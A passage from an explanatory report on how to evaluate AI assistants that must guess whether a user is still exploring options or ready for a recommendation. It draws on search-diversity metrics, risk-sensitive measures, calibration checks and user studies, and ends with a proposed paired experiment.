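| B | 150 | 50 | 80% | 500 |
| Always assumes exploring | 0 | 600 | 40% | 600 |
| Always assumes deciding | 400 | 0 | 60% | 1,200 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B's mistakes do two thirds more harm. Always assuming that people are exploring gives the lowest accuracy, yet it does half as much harm as always assuming that they are deciding. A and B could be the same program with different thresholds, since raising the threshold for making a recommendation reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

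The tie in accuracy also depends on how many people are exploring and how many are deciding. A misreads one explorer in eight and one decider in four. If the proportions were reversed, with 600 people exploring and 400 deciding, A's accuracy would rise to 82.5% and B's would fall to about 74%.

The ranking by cost depends on how bad a premature recommendation is. In the next table, an unneeded overview always costs 1:

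| Cost of a premature recommendation | A | B | Always assumes exploring | Always assumes deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 175 | **125** | 600 | 200 |
| 1 | **200** | **200** | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | **300** | 500 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | **400** | 800 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 650 | 1,550 | **600** | 4,000 |

A does the least harm of the four when a premature recommendation is between one and nine times as bad as an unneeded overview. Developers who are confident that the ratio falls in that range can choose A without knowing its exact value. For short poems, where a wrong guess does little harm, B may be better. If a premature recommendation is more than nine times as bad, giving everyone an overview without estimating their stage does less harm.

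### Scoring one reply for several possible stages

These totals assume that the label determines the reply. Search researchers can score the response itself when people send the same words for different purposes. In *Diversifying Search Results*, Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009) did this for ambiguous queries such as "Flash", which could mean the Adobe software, a comic-book hero or an English village. They scored the page of results separately for each meaning, then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the meanings that more people intend.

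The score they averaged was NDCG, a standard measure of how well a system orders its results. Judges grade each result, and a result counts for more if it has a high grade and appears near the top. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1. The "intent-aware" version is

NDCG-IA = Σ P(meaning | query) × NDCG for that meaning

In the worked example, 70% of people have one meaning in mind and 30% have another. A page of five results scores 0.7396 for the first group and 0.6612 for the second, so its overall score is 0.7 × 0.7396 + 0.3 × 0.6612 = 0.7161. The highest possible score is usually below 1, because no single order of results is best for everyone.

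Agrawal and colleagues dealt with topics, but the same average works for stages. Suppose that 40% of the people who send "which laptop should I get?" are exploring and 60% are deciding, and that judges score three replies from 0 to 1 for each group:

| Reply | For explorers | For deciders | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Recommendation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Contrasting options | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

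Contrasting options have the highest average score, although they are not the best reply for either explorers or deciders. But the recommendation also scores higher than the overview, which conflicts with the assumption that a premature recommendation is three times as bad as an unneeded overview. This happens because scores can't go below 0, even when a reply does more harm than no reply. If the recommendation scored −0.9 for explorers, the gap would be three times as large as the one for deciders, and the recommendation's average would fall to 0.18.

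Search evaluations have had the same limitation. In the 2013 Web Track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, judges could give junk pages a grade of −2, but the measures counted that grade as 0 (Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues, *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, 2014).

Agrawal and colleagues also wrote a program to choose results that would give as many people as possible at least one useful page. They argued that once the official Adobe site is at the top, five more pages about the software add very little. In another example, the top five results include three for the meaning that only 30% of people intend, because the remaining results for the popular meaning are weak. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has already recommended one laptop may help more people by adding a sentence for explorers than by recommending a second laptop. The researchers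 noted that someone who wants opinions on a product needs several useful pages, an exception that matters for users who are deciding.

Their program beat three commercial search engines on about 900 queries, but the same estimates of what people meant were used both to choose the results and to score them. In a fairer test, seven crowdworkers judged each of 200 queries, and the scores used the workers' own choices of meaning. The program still won, but only by 0.869 to 0.860 on the top five results. Developers should likewise score an assistant using people's own accounts of whether they were exploring or deciding, not the assistant's estimates. If an assistant wrongly estimates that 90% of people are deciding, and its score uses that figure, it will score well for recommending too soon.

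Other measures may be better than the intent-aware ones. *Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance* compared a range of measures on TREC data and found that a family called D#-measures had several advantages over them.

### Average gains that hide losses

A new version of an assistant can score higher on average and still serve some people worse. Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012), in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, pointed out that methods which improve search results on average often make them worse for many queries. They proposed training systems both to improve the average and to avoid large losses. Systems trained this way had significantly fewer of the worst failures, with average results about as good as those of the best existing methods.

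The 2013 TREC track adopted a measure of this kind, called URisk. It compares a system with a baseline on each of N queries:

URisk = (1/N) × [sum of gains − (1 + α) × sum of losses]

The number α sets how much extra weight losses get. If α is 0, URisk is the ordinary average change.

Suppose a new version of an assistant recommends laptops sooner than the old one. In five test conversations, four people are deciding, and their scores rise by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The fifth person is exploring, and their score falls by 0.4. The average change is +0.08, so the new version looks better. With α = 1, the weighted loss is 0.8, which equals the total gain, so URisk is 0. With α = 2, the weighted loss is 1.2 and URisk is −0.08.

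Benham, Moffat and Culpepper, in *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, found that researchers had used values of α from 1 to 20, which makes their results hard to compare. They suggested α = 1, which counts losses twice as much as gains, as a reference point because work in behavioural economics has found that people feel a loss of money about twice as strongly as an equal gain. They warned that nobody had shown the same to be true of search results. They also noted that the formula is easy to misread, since α = 2 makes losses count three times as much as gains.

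They were also concerned that URisk penalizes small losses at the same rate as large ones, although people may not notice a slightly worse page. They tried a curve that gave small changes little weight, and it rarely altered which systems looked riskier, but they tested it on only one collection with one measure of quality.

*Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* introduces T-Risk, which divides URisk by its standard error to test for significance. When Benham and colleagues applied T-Risk to eight leading systems from 2012, none differed significantly from the baseline. Even fifty conversations may therefore be too few to show whether a new assistant is riskier.

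URisk doesn't replace measuring how much harm each kind of mistake does, because it counts only changes from the baseline. If the old and new versions both push explorers into buying, it penalizes neither. Developers should also report the average change for each stage, which in the example would show that the new version helped the deciders but hurt the explorer.

### Calibration

An assistant that uses a threshold also needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 80% of the people it considers 80% likely to be deciding should be deciding.

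If recommending a laptop to someone who is exploring has the usual cost of 3, and giving an overview to someone who is deciding has the usual cost of 1, the assistant should recommend a laptop when the chance that the person is deciding is above 75%. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 people and recommends a laptop to all of them. If 80 are deciding, the 20 mistakes cost 60, while giving everyone an overview would have cost 80. But if the assistant is overconfident and only 60 are deciding, following the same rule costs 120, while overviews would have cost 60.

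Neither accuracy nor AUC reliably detects this fault. AUC depends only on how the scores rank people, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged, even though the assistant would then never recommend anything. Hassan and colleagues used accuracy to evaluate their program for detecting struggling searchers, and Athukorala and colleagues used accuracy and AUC. We therefore can't tell from their results whether predictions given a probability of 80% would have been right about 80% of the time.

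To check calibration, developers can group conversations by the assistant's estimate of the probability that the user is deciding, such as 70% to 80%, and compare each group's average estimate with the share of users who were actually deciding. The labels should come from the users themselves, because an assistant calibrated against outsiders' guesses may only have learned to predict those guesses. Developers should also repeat the check for each service, since the share of users who are deciding differs between services.

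Calibration isn't sufficient either. In the earlier example, a system that assigned every user a 60% chance of deciding would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give them all an overview, at a cost of 600.

### Success at each stage

Whether a person ended up better off is harder to score, because success means something different at each stage. Vakkari suggests measures for several parts of a complex task. His are for people writing a text, so the laptop versions below are adaptations:

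| Part of the task | Vakkari's sign of success | For a laptop buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the need is | The person can express more concepts, and a larger share of them are specific | Goes from "a good laptop" to weight, battery life and screen brightness |
| Selecting material | The person takes less from each source but uses more of what they take | Saves fewer reviews and refers to most of them when choosing |
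| Using the material | New terms from a source appear in the person's text | Gives reasons for the choice that came from the assistant's replies |

For the use of material, he proposes a score that a program could calculate. The program would find the new terms that a source contributed to the person's text, weight each by its frequency and prominence there, and divide the total by the length of the source. For example, if prominence is ignored, a 1,000-word guide that contributes terms appearing six times in total in a buyer's notes scores 6/1,000, or 0.006. A 200-word reply that contributes one term appearing twice scores 2/200, or 0.01. The reply scores higher because it contributed more for its length, although the guide contributed more in total.

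This measure does not rely on people's opinions of what helped them, but it counts a false claim copied into the notes as much as a true one. The measure for working out a need has a similar problem. A buyer who repeats six criteria from an overview may understand none of them, so a tester should ask the buyer what each criterion means and whether it matters to them.

Vakkari's review also gives a reason to measure more than the quality of the results. In some studies, people with better search results did better at the task they were searching for, but in others they did no better or even worse. He sees early signs that people do better when they spend less effort on queries and more on reading and using what they find.

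### Purchases, clicks and satisfaction

Companies already collect easier measures, the simplest being whether the person bought something. But an explorer can be well served by learning what matters and leaving to think about it, which this measure doesn't count as a success. It does count an explorer who buys the first laptop an assistant names, unless they later return it. In the shopping logs of Su and colleagues, people bought something in about one session in ten, whatever their intent.

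Clicks and dwell time mean different things at different stages. Vakkari expects people to open fewer results once they have a focus. If so, a fall in clicks could mean either progress or worse results. He also cites evidence that people spend the longest on documents of borderline relevance. In one study of people writing a long text, the documents they kept open longest tended to be less useful. But he expects longer visits to indicate more useful documents once people have chosen their sources and started working with them.

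Satisfaction seems closer to what matters, but people can be satisfied with a bad decision. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The correct choice was always the car with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave people either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. The first four choices were easy for the model, but the last included a car whose cargo space it tended to get wrong.

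| | Traditional search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People who used the language model were much happier with the experience than the other group, though they got the last choice wrong more than half the time. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable. Nobody who received a wrong answer ran another query to check it.

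In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted numbers that the model had generated with low probability. Without highlighting, 26% of people got the difficult choice right. With it, 53% to 58% did, mostly because they made further queries. Showing uncertainty can therefore help people recover from a mistake. An assistant could similarly show that it is guessing the user's stage by saying "I'm assuming you haven't picked any models yet", although this experiment didn't test that.

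The experiments were run in spring 2023 and current models make fewer factual errors, so the 47% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for today's assistants. The gap between satisfaction and accuracy may last longer, because it depends on whether people can recognise a bad answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people used a chatbot that was wrong on three of six factual questions, and they could check its answers elsewhere. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on anything about the answer.

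These experiments measure how much a wrong fact harms someone who is deciding. The participants had their options from the start, and Spatharioti and colleagues also gave theirs the criterion. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes a larger experiment with the same limitation, in which 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to choose among three smartphones or theme parks by criteria they had been given. None of these people had to find out what options existed or what they cared about.

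### What explorers lose

The closest evidence on explorers comes from *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* by Allu and Kagan (2026), who asked residents of New York and New Jersey to pick an event from several thousand coming up in New York City. Some used ordinary filters for date and type, some used a chat assistant, and some used filters with an AI-powered search box. Participants had a chance of winning tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

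The researchers also measured how much each person valued their event, using a method that makes honesty the best strategy. In its usual form, a person states the most they would pay, and a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person buys at that price. Honesty is best because overstating risks paying too much and understating risks missing a good deal.

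People who used the combined version valued their events 22% more than people who used only the chat assistant, and those who used filters valued theirs 12% more. The chat-only group also spent 26% longer on the task. Newer models made no significant difference, and GPT-5.4 did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

Chat mainly hurt people who were exploring. Those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with it. Allu and Kagan found two likely reasons. Without a menu, people asked only for kinds of event they already had in mind, some of which weren't in the catalogue. They also put their effort into writing requests, then often took one of the first suggestions instead of examining the list. This fits Vakkari's view that effort is better spent reading results than writing queries.

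This is the best sign so far that a poorly suited response hurts explorers more than people with a target. It isn't a direct measure of a misreading, because the chat assistant didn't treat anyone as a decider. The researchers also didn't assign people to explore, so explorers may have differed from the others in ways that mattered. The stakes were also lower than in a decision like buying a laptop, since a poor choice meant only a disappointing evening.

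Satisfaction and valuation mostly agreed in this experiment, and Allu and Kagan concluded that platforms could rely on surveys. This doesn't necessarily contradict the SUV results. People are good judges of whether a concert appeals to them, but they can't tell that a cargo figure is wrong just by reading it. Someone exploring laptops can judge whether they like a screen, but not whether the assistant left out a better one.

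In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people build an investment portfolio with two assistants. One recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on them. The comments fitted better with how participants were already thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. But the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas, and participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. A recommendation therefore doesn't always narrow the options people consider, perhaps because some people treat it as an example rather than an answer.

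Showing people more options doesn't reliably help them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites a field experiment by Long and colleagues (2025), in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search. People who never start searching don't learn much either, though fewer purchases might also mean that shoppers are being more careful. AI agents that shop for people can have trouble with long lists too. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from, and customers were worse off when the agents saw more search results. The loss was smallest with GPT-4o, at 4.3% when the agent started with 100 results instead of three.

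### A paired test

None of these experiments compared what happened when people at a known stage got a reply that fit that stage with what happened when they got one that didn't. A test that did so could replace the invented costs with measured ones.

Researchers would recruit people who are thinking of buying a laptop and ask them, before the conversation, whether they have already chosen and which models they are considering. The answers would show what stage each person is at, from exploring to deciding. Everyone would then send the same first message, "which laptop should I get?" The researchers would randomly assign each person an overview, a recommendation, a clarifying question or a set of contrasting options as the first reply, and the assistant would continue normally from there. Because assignment is random, any difference in outcome between explorers who got an overview and those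 who got a recommendation would be due to the reply.

Two weeks later, participants choose a laptop that they have a chance of winning, and state its value to them by Allu and Kagan's method. Using money for everyone matters, because the threshold depends on the ratio of two costs, and a ratio between "criteria learned" and "minutes wasted" would be meaningless. The average values might look like this:

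| | After an overview | After a recommendation | Cost of the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | $840 | $780 | $60 |
| Deciding | $880 | $900 | $20 |

With these invented figures, a premature recommendation would be three times as bad as an unneeded overview, so the threshold would be 75%. A full calculation would also subtract something for the time people spent.

The smaller cost would be much harder to measure. If the values people state have a standard deviation of about $200, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the $60 difference, and nearly 1,600 in each group for the $20 difference. The writing study for *DiscoverLLM* had 75 participants in total, so its failure to find large differences in ratings is weak evidence about costs of this size.

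The same participants can provide measures for each stage:

| Stage | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Which kinds of laptop and which criteria they can explain without help | The next day |
| Deciding | Whether the choice meets the criteria they gave at the start, and any that they added for good reasons | When they choose |
| Executing | Whether they found the exact model, and how long it took | During the conversation |

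To test complete assistants instead of single replies, researchers would let each assistant write its own first reply. Judges who don't know which assistant wrote it would then score how well it suits a user who is exploring and one who is deciding. When both users send the same first message, an assistant with no memory of them can't do better than chance at telling which is which, so the first reply shows how well it handles uncertainty. Its estimates of the user's stage are worth scoring only from the second message, when users have said something that distinguishes them.

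The test should also measure recovery. Suppose a decider gets an overview and answers, "I've already narrowed it to two laptops." An assistant that then compares the two has recovered in one turn, while one that asks what the laptop is for has not. Researchers can record how many turns recovery takes, how many people leave before it happens, and whether those who stay choose as well as people whose first reply was suitable. They should also follow up with everyone who leaves. In the SUV experiment, people who got a wrong answer didn't complain or try again, so counting only complaints would miss many failures.

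Simulated users can repeat the test thousands of times at little cost, so they are useful for finding obvious faults before real people take part. They are less reliable for estimating how much harm a misreading does. Chen's simulated customers lost interest less often than real ones. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams doing creative work with AI, found that a large panel of language models acting as judges detected the overall effect of giving teams access to AI but missed the effect of when they got it. Such judges may also miss the difference between a timely recommendation and a premature one.

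Researchers could check whether simulated users respond to a misreading as real people do by building a simulated copy of each participant from their answers before the conversation, then running the same test on the copies. The copies would have to show the same loss as real people when an explorer gets a recommendation too soon, not just value their laptops at about the same amount on average. If they didn't, developers who relied on them could release an assistant that rushes people into buying and never see the harm in their tests.
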